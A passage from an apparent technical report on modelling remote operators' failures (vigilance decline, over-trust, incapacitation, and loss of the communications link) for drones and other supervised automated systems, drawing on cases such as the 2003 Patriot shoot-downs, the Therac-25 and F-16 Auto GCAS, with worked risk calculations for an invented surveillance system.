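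Skill loss is the easiest to add to the corridor calculation. Deciding and acting take 8 of the typical 30 seconds. If months without practice doubled that time, the median would rise to 38 seconds and the failure probability would rise from 0.010 to 0.064. Boredom is harder to represent because attention drifts over a shift. The PAL model, described in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, uses system dynamics to model how task load, attention and performance change together. An analyst could use such a model to estimate how likely the operator is to be looking elsewhere at a given hour.

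### How quickly detection declines

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, tested 22 US soldiers in a drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. They spent two hours with four events a minute and two hours with 19. At four events a minute, their accuracy was about 92 per cent in the first 15 minutes, 88 per cent in the next 15 and roughly 80 per cent after that. At 19 events a minute, it averaged about 91 per cent and showed no significant decline, although it did decline when the soldiers repeated the task on another day.

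The soldiers were not drone operators, and even the slow condition gave them something to detect every 15 seconds, whereas the corridor operator waits about 31 shifts for a demand. An analyst therefore cannot take an error rate of 20 per cent from this experiment, but the shape of the curve is useful. If detection drops in the first half-hour and then levels off, cutting a shift from eight hours to six removes almost none of the loss.

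Researchers disagree about why attention declines. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports that Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of being in control. Real workplaces may not have these features. Warm and colleagues argue that automation makes a decline more likely however good the display is, because it turns the operator from a controller into a monitor. Designers can prevent much of the decline with a more engaging task if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right, they should expect it in any system that a person only supervises. The soldiers' tablet task cannot show which explanation is right because it closely resembled a laboratory display.

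### Four hours with little to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a richer task. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis supervised by Mary Cummings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

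Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. An automated planner scheduled the vehicles and prompted the participant to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. The session lasted four hours, a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became detectable each hour. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and had snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access. Hart tested 39 people aged 19 to 32, of whom 43 per cent had military experience. Software failures spoiled the data from nine participants.

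Researchers coded the participants' attention from video. On average, participants spent 34 per cent of the time attending only to the interface, 22 per cent watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44 per cent not watching it at all. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. This gives Warm some support, since attention fell even though participants had a varied mission and could intervene whenever they liked. But Hart measured where people directed their attention, not how many signals they detected.

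The mission required participants to be busy for only 1.9 per cent of the time, but they were busy for 11.4 per cent because they created extra searches and asked for extra plans. The three groups were about equally busy despite their different prompts. A model that counts only required tasks would therefore underestimate how much an operator does. Busier participants found and destroyed targets more effectively, but they interrupted the planner, so the vehicles tracked targets less well. They also answered questions about the situation less accurately.

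Mastracchio and colleagues report that the best performer, a 19-year-old student, gave the interface her undivided attention for 75 per cent of the time, more than anyone else. The runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower. He spent about two hours in a political debate with another participant but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The researchers conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

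This strategy worked because the simulation was slow. By Hart's figures, the runner-up was distracted for about 89 minutes. If all of that fell within the debate, he looked away for about a minute at a time, enough to use up the 60 seconds available in the corridor example. MIT News reported that operators performed better with a little distraction, but every participant had distractions available, so the experiment could not show that distraction helped.

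Hart also compared the results with an earlier study of participants with a moderate workload. The low-workload group had both the best and the worst scores. Five of its 30 members destroyed neither hostile vehicle, and more than a third destroyed both. The comparison is rough because the earlier sessions lasted only ten minutes and had more targets. Still, if low workload mainly widens the differences between people, an average score will not show which operators are most likely to fail on a demand.

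The share of time distracted also varies between studies. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave nine MIT students two four-hour sessions on the same simulation software. The students were distracted for 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Hart's experiment. Most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they got bored, which may explain part of the difference. A designer who plans to rely on such a percentage should measure it with the people who will do the job.

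### The Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working with the system in the late 1970s, describes its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is more likely to misidentify an aircraft. But the Army came to rely on the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, while reducing its crews' training and experience.

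During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News. In the first incident, the system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the rules allowed the crew to engage it in self-defence. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before the system could fire.

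The second look failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries below him were in automatic mode, so his order released a missile. Hawley believes the missile searched for a target that did not exist and found the F-18 instead. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both incidents had done what they were trained to do.

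The general who asked for Hawley's help described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley agrees that vigilance is part of the problem, but his account points at least as much to over-trust. The crews had seen the tracks, and they had learned to follow drills and to treat the system as reliable, so a fully alert crew with the same training might well have fired too.

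The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also investigated. According to SpaceNews, the panel found that operators were trained to trust the software and needed more involvement and control. The panel also found that the equipment meant to identify coalition aircraft as friendly had performed very poorly, so the crews' trust was only one of several causes.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which fits Hawley's count of two in 11. An analyst can't calculate the crews' rate of failure on demand from this figure without also knowing how often the system misidentified an aircraft, including the times a crew held its fire.

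In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and found that operators' work had generally shifted from active control to passive supervision. They argue that real control requires an operator to understand both the current situation and how the system selects targets, and to be able to scrutinise its decisions. An attentive operator could lack all three. They consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea". After 2003, the Army taught crews to query the system's classifications and had them practise incidents like the two shoot-downs. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

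### Slow responses and missed signals

In the invented system, suppose that 8 per cent of demands arrive during long quiet spells. These do not include the end of the night shift, which the fatigue estimate already covers. The operator is rested but takes five seconds longer to notice the track, so the median response rises from 30 to 35 seconds:

P(T > 60) = 1 − Φ(ln(60/35)/0.3) = 1 − Φ(1.80) ≈ 0.036.

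These demands contribute 0.08 × 0.036 = 0.0029 to the average, or nearly a third of the corridor's limit of 0.01.

Now suppose that on 5 per cent of these demands the operator never notices the track at all. If m is the probability of a missed signal,

P(H | M) = m + (1 − m) × P(T > 60) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.036 ≈ 0.084.

The failure probability more than doubles, although the operator is no slower when a response does come.

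An analyst could also get 0.084 without a separate term for missed signals by raising the median to almost 40 seconds. The two models would then give the same result when the operator has 60 seconds, but they would lead to different decisions about what to do next. The designers could, for example, keep the routes farther from the corridor, which would give the operator 90 seconds.

| Model | 60 seconds available | 90 seconds available |
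|---|---|---|
| Slow responses only, median almost 40 seconds | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| Median of 35 seconds, plus 5 per cent missed signals | 0.084 | 0.051 |

If the model includes only slow responses, the longer distance appears to solve the problem, but most of the failures remain once a separate term for missed signals is added, because extra time does not help an operator who never notices the signal. An alarm would be a better remedy. Researchers who time operators in a simulator should therefore record missed signals separately instead of dropping them from the response times.

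Over-trust needs a similar term. In the base scenario, the planner turns the aircraft while avoiding bad weather, so an operator who sees the track bend may assume that the planner has a good reason. The operator then sends no command, just as if they had missed the signal, but a brighter track on the map would not help because they have already seen the bend. Researchers can often tell the two failures apart by asking the operator afterwards what the aircraft was doing.

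### The operator who only approves

Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that someone who only approves what the machine proposes is "not a safeguard but a design failure". He wrote that nobody can concentrate on a job that mostly consists of doing nothing, and that operators lose their skills until they only appear to supervise.

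His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Because the messages were rarely meaningful, operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case an operator restarted the machine several times and repeated the overdose.

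The Therac-25's operators were constantly pressing keys, so the case is better evidence about meaningless prompts than about idleness. Dickerson also claims that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight. Whether this is true depends on how the designers respond to having a person there. Suppose an inattentive approver still stops one wrong action in five. If nothing else changes, harm falls by a fifth. But if the designers relax other safeguards because a person approves everything, and wrong actions become 50 per cent more common, harm rises by a fifth (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

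### Remedies and the cost of false alarms

Designers can give the operator more active work. In Hart's experiment, participants who did more in the interface also paid more attention to it, but attentive people may have chosen to do more. Kelley and colleagues had some soldiers steer a camera as a second task and found no clear benefit, though their groups of five to ten people were too small to rule one out. In the corridor example, camera work took the operator's eyes off the map, which raised the failure probability to 0.058. Comparing each new route with the corridor would be a better task, if there are few enough routes that checking them doesn't become another stream of approvals.

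Forced reviews require the operator to examine a sample of the machine's decisions. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) includes them in a design for submarines, where a sailor monitors AI-generated security alerts alongside other duties. The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and show fewer low-value alerts at busy times. Conklin and colleagues warn that this could teach the sailor to approve whatever remains, and propose periodic forced reviews to prevent it. They have not tested the design, and they call their central claim, that such data can predict when people review badly, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

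The standby order for the Patriot launchers was also a kind of forced review, and it failed because the officer did not realise what his next order would do. A reviewer needs to know what approval will cause and to have evidence beyond the machine's own conclusion. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that followed security analysts working with large language models. The analysts used the models mainly to make sense of events and seldom for final decisions, and Singh and colleagues advised showing them evidence instead of recommendations.

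Reviews would rarely catch the stray aircraft directly. After noticing it, the operator typically needs another 18 seconds, so a review has to begin within the first 42 seconds of the demand. With one review every ten minutes, that would happen on 7 per cent of demands (42/600). Most of the benefit would have to come from better attention between reviews.

Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried a simpler prompt, playing chimes at a varying rate during one of the two sessions to remind students to look at the display. The chimes did not improve performance overall, and some students were confused because they were already paying attention. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them, but this is a single case.

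Planted test events, which are also useful for testing a system, are meant here to maintain attention by giving the operator something to find. Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that people become more complacent when a machine's reliability is constant than when it varies, which suggests that occasional planted errors could help. The soldiers' better accuracy with frequent events also suggests this, although 19 events a minute is very different from one a shift. However, Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests that crews may learn to recognise the kinds of error that trainers plant and still miss others.

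Planted events can also make the operator careless. With one planted stray aircraft per shift and a real one about once in 31 shifts, 97 per cent of those the operator sees would be tests. An operator who can treat suspected tests casually will get into the habit of treating stray aircraft casually.

An alarm with one false alert per shift would be wrong just as often. Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 85 to 99.4 per cent of alarms were invalid, and others in which false alarms slowed the response to real events. They also cite a figure of 83 per cent false alerts in security operations centres, though it comes from a company that sells security products. The earlier SPAR-H estimate of 0.002 with an alarm was for a clear and unambiguous signal. An operator who has learned to dismiss the alarm might do little better than one with no alarm. Designers can lower the alarm's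 sensitivity to reduce false alerts, but it will then miss some real incursions or sound later.

Rotation makes sense if detection is best in the first quarter-hour. Kelley and colleagues suggest switching tasks at set intervals, which a single operator can do without extra staff. Replacing the operator every half-hour would be much harder. An eight-hour shift would have 15 handovers, and each new operator might spend much of the half-hour working out what was going on, as Bainbridge's plant operators did before taking over. Moving operators between jobs can also worsen skill loss. Hawley complains that the Army moves Patriot operators on before they have had enough hands-on practice to become truly proficient.

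## Modelling an operator who is incapacitated or absent

An operator who has fainted, left the room or taken cover will miss every signal until somebody else takes over, whereas a bored operator who misses one signal may still notice the next. The analyst therefore has to estimate how often operators become unavailable and how long the vehicle then goes unsupervised.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) grades incapacitation from partial to total and from subtle to obvious, and separates sudden from gradual onset. A military analyst also has to account for healthy operators who are away from the console or under fire.

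| Case | Example | What the control station's data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and obvious | The operator has a seizure | Inputs stop |
| Gradual and unnoticed | Fumes slowly confuse the operator | Inputs continue, but some are late or wrong |
| Absent from the post | The operator goes to the toilet and nobody covers the console | Inputs stop |
| Unable to act because under attack | The operator takes cover from a drone | Inputs stop, perhaps together with the link |

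An operator who falls asleep from fatigue is totally incapacitated until somebody wakes them.

### Why the unnoticed case is the worst

A confused operator keeps pressing keys, so a monitor that checks for activity detects no problem and the backup never starts. The operator can also send harmful commands, which an unconscious person cannot. ICAO notes that a pilot who is confused or stubborn but can still move and speak is difficult to deal with. Such a pilot may not know that anything is wrong, or may deny it.

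Airlines train pilots to suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks, or to one remark while the aircraft is well off its planned path. In a 1971 simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's simulated impairment, even from the next seat.

Subtle incapacitation also seems to be more common than total incapacitation. In a survey of 6,300 European pilots, respondents reported taking control from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once in 1,667 flight hours, and from a totally incapacitated one about once in 10,000. These figures rely on pilots' recollections, but they are among the few available because nobody systematically records partial incapacitation.

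### From onset to the return of control

For rare events, the share of demands that find the operator out of action is roughly the number of dropouts per hour multiplied by the hours until somebody else takes over. Suppose the surveillance operator drops out once in 4,000 hours, or 500 shifts, and nobody notices until the shift ends, four hours later on average:

1/4,000 × 4 = 0.001.

The operator is then unavailable in 0.1 per cent of demands. The design has no other fallback, so failure is certain in these cases. They add 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 to the average probability of failure, which is a tenth of the corridor's limit of 0.01.

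This figure assumes that a colleague covers every break. If the operator instead left the console empty for three five-minute toilet breaks a shift, 3.1 per cent of demands would arrive during a break (15/480), which alone is three times the corridor's allowance.

To shorten the four hours, the designers could add a monitor and keep a second operator in the next room. The analyst would model the sequence step by step. The times in this example are invented.

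| Step | What happens | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The operator faints | 0 |
| Detection | After five minutes without an input, a prompt appears and goes unanswered for 30 seconds | 5.5 min |
| Decision | A supervisor calls, gets no reply and declares the operator out of action | 6.5 min |
| Transfer | The second operator arrives, logs in and checks all four aircraft | 12 min |
| Return of control | The first operator resumes work after a medical check and a briefing | Next day at the earliest |

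For those 12 minutes the aircraft receive no commands and behave as they would after losing the link. The backup would also arrive too late for a demand that began just after the operator fainted, since that leaves only 60 seconds to respond. The backup helps by shortening the period when nobody is there to respond to a new demand. The share of demands that begin in that period falls to 1/4,000 × 0.2 = 0.00005, one twentieth of the original value.

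That result assumes the monitor detects every case. If a quarter of dropouts are subtle and the operator keeps answering prompts, the share is

0.25 × 0.001 + 0.75 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.0003.

The unnoticed quarter now accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining risk, and a faster second operator would hardly reduce it.

### Choosing a timeout

The monitor could also transfer control without a prompt once the operator has been inactive for a set time. A shorter timeout takes control from healthy operators more often but reduces the time the aircraft is unsupervised when an operator is incapacitated. If a healthy operator on a quiet shift touches the controls at random intervals averaging two minutes, gaps longer than *t* minutes occur on average 30 × e^(−t/2) times per hour.

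| Timeout | False takeovers per shift | False takeovers for each real dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 9,900 |
| 10 minutes | 1.6 | 810 |
| 15 minutes | 0.13 | 66 |
| 20 minutes | 0.011 | 5 |

An operator who is attentively watching the map with nothing to correct produces the same data as one who has fainted. Rutten and colleagues describe an Airbus monitor that gave a visual alert when the pilots had not used certain systems for a set period, and sounded an alarm a minute later. In a trial with 28 pilots, inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably.

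A prompt improves the trade-off between false takeovers and detection time. With a five-minute timeout, the operator would get about 20 prompts per shift. If a healthy operator misses one prompt in 1,000, a false takeover happens about once in 50 shifts, and the monitor detects a collapse within 5.5 minutes.

Railways have long used a similar device, the dead man's switch. If the driver doesn't operate it regularly, it warns the driver and then brakes the train. Its faults would also affect a control station. Drivers can learn to respond automatically, without being alert. The device can also register a response from an incapacitated driver, particularly if it uses a foot pedal, as happened in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia. A prompt that asked which aircraft was closest to the corridor would be harder to answer by habit, and a confused operator might get it wrong.

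Sensors on the body have the same trade-off. Rutten and colleagues report that sensitive settings cause many false warnings, but that with stricter settings a pilot may have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the algorithm can reliably detect it. They found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needs no timeout because it monitors the aircraft's path instead of the pilot. It predicts that path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, climbs at 5 G and then returns control. The response is the same whether the pilot is blacked out, disoriented or distracted, because the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) designed the system around the collision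 that these conditions cause.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet dived steeply from 17,000 feet in full afterburner, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Point of recovery*. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that it fell below 4,400 feet and that the student was less than four seconds from death when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The instructor, flying nearby, had seen the dive in time and called "recover" over the radio, but he could not take control of the student's jet.

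Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, a count that is not limited to blackouts. In tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which is still consistent with a failure probability of about 0.002. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flights into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

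Auto GCAS can still take control from a healthy pilot, such as one flying low on purpose. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until the last moment to act, so its false-alarm trade-off is about how close the aircraft gets to the ground rather than how many minutes pass without pilot input.

A geofence would do much the same for the helicopter corridor. It would turn the aircraft away whether the operator had fainted, gone to the toilet or missed the track, and nobody would have to work out which had happened.

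### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to examine whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", mainly because of problems with detecting incapacitation, with cross-checking and with the grogginess of a newly woken pilot.

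An American study put medical incapacitation among pilots at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, whereas the European survey's figure for total incapacitation is more than 200 times higher. The survey relied on memory, and many pilots counted falling asleep as incapacitation. More than 4,600 people started the questionnaire without finishing it, so those who had experienced incapacitation may be over-represented.

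The choice of incapacitation rate determines how good a detector has to be. Rutten and colleagues argue that failures to detect incapacitation should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If this limit applies to incapacitation and missed detection together, the American medical rate is low enough to meet it without any detector. The detector would have to catch 90 per cent of cases at the survey's rate for total incapacitation, and about 98 per cent at its rate for subtle incapacitation.

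The final report sets a benchmark of 90 seconds for detecting incapacitation, the average from the 1971 study. Cabin crew checking every 15 minutes would discover a collapse seven and a half minutes late on average, and might not recognise subtle confusion. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) also describes the sensors and algorithms for detection as missing or not reliable enough.

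Transfer is also slow. The resting pilot may need several minutes to reach the cockpit, and earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. In one simulator experiment, most participants found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period before getting involved. In another, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

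Rutten and colleagues also count an urgent need for the toilet as incapacitation. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average, and the single-pilot periods in the experiments lasted two and a half hours. A designer who models only heart attacks and seizures would miss a much more predictable reason for a pilot to leave the controls.

### What does not carry over to a ground station

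When an F-16 pilot blacks out, the jet may start to dive, and the onboard Auto GCAS software can detect the dive. If a remote operator faints, the autopilot keeps all four aircraft flying smoothly, so software cannot detect the problem from their motion. Auto GCAS also requires a danger that a computer can calculate from a map. The helicopter corridor qualifies because its boundaries are fixed. But the armed drone in the European Defence Agency's case study cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones, so a similar system could not protect friendly forces.

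The airline rates do not apply here either, because they describe people who have passed regular medical examinations and they exclude enemy action. A ground station, however, has room for a second person who is awake, which would avoid the delay from sleep inertia. An airliner in cruise can often fly safely for several minutes with nobody in control, but a surveillance aircraft heading for the corridor has only one minute.

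### Four properties of a safe transfer

In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) reviews research on remotely controlled four-legged robots. He says that a transfer of control from an impaired operator should be graduated, reversible and resistant to attack, and should keep the robot stable.

A graduated transfer removes the operator's authority in steps. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of control for ground robots. Under direct control, the operator has full authority. Under safeguarded control, the robot can refuse dangerous commands, and under shared control it can also adjust them. Under supervised autonomy, it drives itself while a person watches. A robot could move through these levels as a drowsy operator's responses got worse, although it might then override a reasonable command. Supervised autonomy still requires a supervisor, so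 someone else must replace an unconscious operator. The F-16 has time for only one intermediate step, the prompt.

Stability during a transfer of control matters most for a machine that cannot simply stop. According to Sabouri, a walking robot must correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds on stairs can make it miss a step. If control passes to another operator while the robot is on stairs, it may fall on someone. The onboard controller should therefore keep the robot balanced throughout the transfer, which should wait until the robot is standing still if possible. The surveillance aircraft's autopilot has to hold course and altitude while the second operator logs in.

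The five-minute monitor shows why a monitor must resist attack. If it counted inputs as they reached the aircraft, an attacker who blocked the commands could make a healthy operator appear unconscious and trigger a transfer. Counting inputs at the console would prevent this particular attack.

Auto GCAS simply gives control back once the jet is on a safe path. That suits a brief blackout or a distracted pilot, but would be dangerous with a confused operator who felt fine and took control straight back. EASA's guidance for pilots who nap in the cockpit requires 20 minutes of recovery before they take control again. For the surveillance system, a healthy operator who had missed a prompt should be able to resume within seconds, perhaps by answering a question about the current situation. An operator who had fainted should need the supervisor's agreement to resume.

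### Drone crews as targets

Crews near the front can be killed or driven from their posts. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) reported that a Russian unit called Rubicon tracks and kills Ukrainian drone operators. An officer in Ukraine's Rubizh brigade said in 24 Канал's *Цель номер один* that pilots had become the Russians' main target over the past year and that his unit now moved their positions every few days. During each move, the crew cannot easily supervise anything.

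Distance from the front reduces the danger to operators but does not remove it. In November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff said its forces had hit a Russian drone control point in Berdyansk, 107 kilometres behind the front (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*, 2026).

The radio link helps the enemy find the crew. *Velika promjena na bojištu*, an article in the Croatian outlet tportal citing the Financial Times, reports that Rubicon looks for antennas on high ground and tall buildings, where pilots get a clear path for the signal. A strike on such a position can kill the operator, wreck the console and cut the link at once. A crew that switches off its transmitter to hide also loses the link, even if nobody is hurt.

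A second operator in the same place therefore offers much less protection than one whose dropouts are independent of the first's. Suppose each of two operators is out of action in 0.1 per cent of demands. If their dropouts were independent, both would be out in one demand in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But if half of each operator's dropouts came from strikes that hit both, both would be out in at least one demand in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Airline crews are vulnerable in the same way. In the Helios Airways accident of 2005, lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots.

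Relief crews can face the same danger when they take over a position. In *‘In war you can’t start over’*, Ukrainian drone operator Kateryna Avdieieva told Ward that the crew that relieved hers at one position ended up in a firefight with enemy infantry. The backup operator should have a separate position and antenna, and should already be receiving the aircraft's data.

These accounts do not provide a casualty rate for the model. HuffPost's *Ucrania fulmina el peligroso centro secreto ruso de drones* (2026) repeats a claim that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, citing only unspecified military reports. The 0.1 per cent in the corridor example would suit a protected base better than a dugout. For a crew near the front, the analyst should model a strike as one event that removes both the operator and the link, because multiplying their small probabilities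 as if they were independent would greatly understate the chance of losing both.

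## Loss of the communications link and technical failure

If the radio or satellite link fails, even a rested and attentive remote operator cannot turn the aircraft. Fatigue and boredom make an operator slower or less likely to notice a problem. A nap or an alarm makes a timely response more likely in those cases, but neither helps while commands cannot reach the aircraft.

Suppose that each aircraft in the invented surveillance system loses its link about once in 10 flight hours, for nine minutes on average:

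1/10 × 9/60 = 0.015.

If demands arrive at random, the link is down for 1.5 per cent of them. Failure is certain in these cases, because an aircraft without a link keeps following the planner's latest route and the design has no geofence. They contribute 0.015 × 1 = 0.015 to the average probability of failure. This alone is one and a half times the corridor's limit of 0.01, so the design would be unacceptable even if the operator handled every other demand correctly and in time.

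The assumption that demands arrive at random is doubtful. In the base scenario the planner turns the aircraft to avoid bad weather, and heavy rain weakens many satellite signals. If the same storms cause both, the link will be down in a larger share of demands than of flight hours. Jamming can have a similar effect. The share of flight hours with the link down is easy to measure, because ground stations can log every outage. A thousand flight hours would yield about 100 outages, whereas an operator faces only about six demands a year.

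### Partial failures of the link and the control station

Many failures leave the operator with some information or some control, and an analyst should model them separately.

| Failure | What happens in the corridor example | How to model it |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | The operator can neither follow the aircraft nor turn it | Certain failure unless the link returns in time |
| Commands fail, position data still arrive | The operator watches the aircraft enter the corridor | Certain failure unless the link returns in time |
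| Position data fail, commands still arrive | The operator could turn the aircraft but sees no reason to | A missed signal, unless the display shows how old the data are |
| Long delay | The turn command arrives late | Extra seconds in the time needed |
| Poor video | Little changes, because the operator relies on the map | Slower noticing and understanding in tasks that need the camera |
| Control station failure | The screen freezes or ignores inputs while the radio still works | Time to move to another console, with its own chance of error |

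Delay is the easiest of these to add to the calculation. If the link takes 12 seconds instead of 2, the median response rises from 30 to 40 seconds and the failure probability from 0.010 to 0.088. A supervisor who occasionally commands a turn can still work with such a link most of the time, but nobody could fly an aircraft manually over it.

The loss of position data is dangerous because it is easy to miss. A frozen map can look the same as a live one on which nothing is wrong. All four aircraft appear to be on course, at their last reported positions. The operator can still send commands, so might prevent the incursion if the map dimmed an aircraft's symbol as soon as its position was a few seconds old.

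A control station can fail even when the communications link works. On 25 April 2006, a console froze while US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, the type the US Air Force calls the Reaper, near Nogales, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident investigation, the pilot moved to the neighbouring console but did not first match its lever positions to those on the frozen one, although the checklist required this. The lever there that had controlled the camera's iris now controlled the fuel supply, and its position shut down the engine.

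The pilot saw the aircraft descending and did not know why. He switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the aircraft's *lost-link behaviour*, the actions a vehicle is designed to take by itself when it loses the link. This aircraft was designed to climb first, which it could not do without an engine, and it crashed without injuring anyone. Investigators found that the consoles had locked up nine times in the three months before the accident.

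The second console was the fallback for the first, but switching to it required a step that a pilot could easily forget under pressure. An analyst who models a spare console as an instant replacement therefore leaves out the time needed to switch and the errors a pilot may make while switching. The lost-link behaviour also worked only while the engine was running.

### Four link states and the transitions between them

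Designers can model the link with four states: connected, degraded, lost and recovered. For each transition they specify what triggers it, how long the trigger must last, what the vehicle then does and what the operator sees. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an *operating state* as a variable that reflects the system's status, and a *state transition matrix* as a description of the system's ability to move from one state to another. When a software update adds or revises an operating state, the Pentagon's testing office can order further tests of the system's behaviour in that state. A change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.

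The following values are invented and would suit a redesigned surveillance system.

| Transition | Trigger and timer | What the aircraft does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to degraded | A fifth of messages missing, or a delay above 2 seconds, for 3 seconds | Keeps its route and accepts no new one from the planner | Length of the delay and age of each position |
| Degraded to connected | Both values normal for 10 seconds | Accepts new routes again | Normal display |
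| Connected or degraded to lost | No valid message for 10 seconds | Starts its lost-link behaviour | Last known position, time of loss and predicted path |
| Lost to recovered | Valid messages in both directions for 15 seconds | Continues its lost-link behaviour | Current position and a list of what has changed |
| Recovered to connected | The operator reviews the list and takes control; no timer | Obeys the operator | Confirmation of who is in control |
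| Recovered to lost | No valid message for 10 seconds | Continues its lost-link behaviour | The same as after the first loss |

The aircraft waits longer to leave the lost-link state than to enter it, because a link at the edge of its range may drop and return every few seconds. If the two timers were equal, the aircraft would keep starting and abandoning its lost-link behaviour, and the operator would struggle to tell which instructions it was following.

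The aircraft's software enters the lost state when an expected message stops arriving. That message should come from the console that accepts the operator's inputs. If the software only checks for a radio signal, a frozen console will not trigger the lost state as long as the antenna keeps transmitting.

The two ends of the link can also be in different states. When only the position data fail, the ground station registers a loss while the aircraft still receives messages and continues on its route. Each message should therefore include the time when its sender last received one from the other end. The aircraft's software can then detect that nothing it sends is arriving and start the lost-link behaviour.

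### Choosing the lost-link behaviour

No lost-link behaviour is safe everywhere, so designers have to compare the harm each could do in the places where the vehicle will operate.

| Behaviour | When it works well | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The outage is short | The vehicle runs out of fuel, drifts into other traffic or becomes an easy target |
| Return to base | The route home is clear and up to date | The vehicle crosses forbidden airspace, hits terrain or leads an enemy to the base |
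| Land or stop at once | The vehicle is small and the ground is empty | It lands on people, blocks a road or falls into enemy hands |
| Continue within limits | The task is harmless or nearly finished | The vehicle acts on information that is no longer true |

A ground robot can often stop, though on a narrow road it may trap the vehicles behind it. An aircraft can circle for a while but eventually has to land. The armed drone in the European Defence Agency's case study continued its attack, which turned out well because it was targeting the right vehicle.

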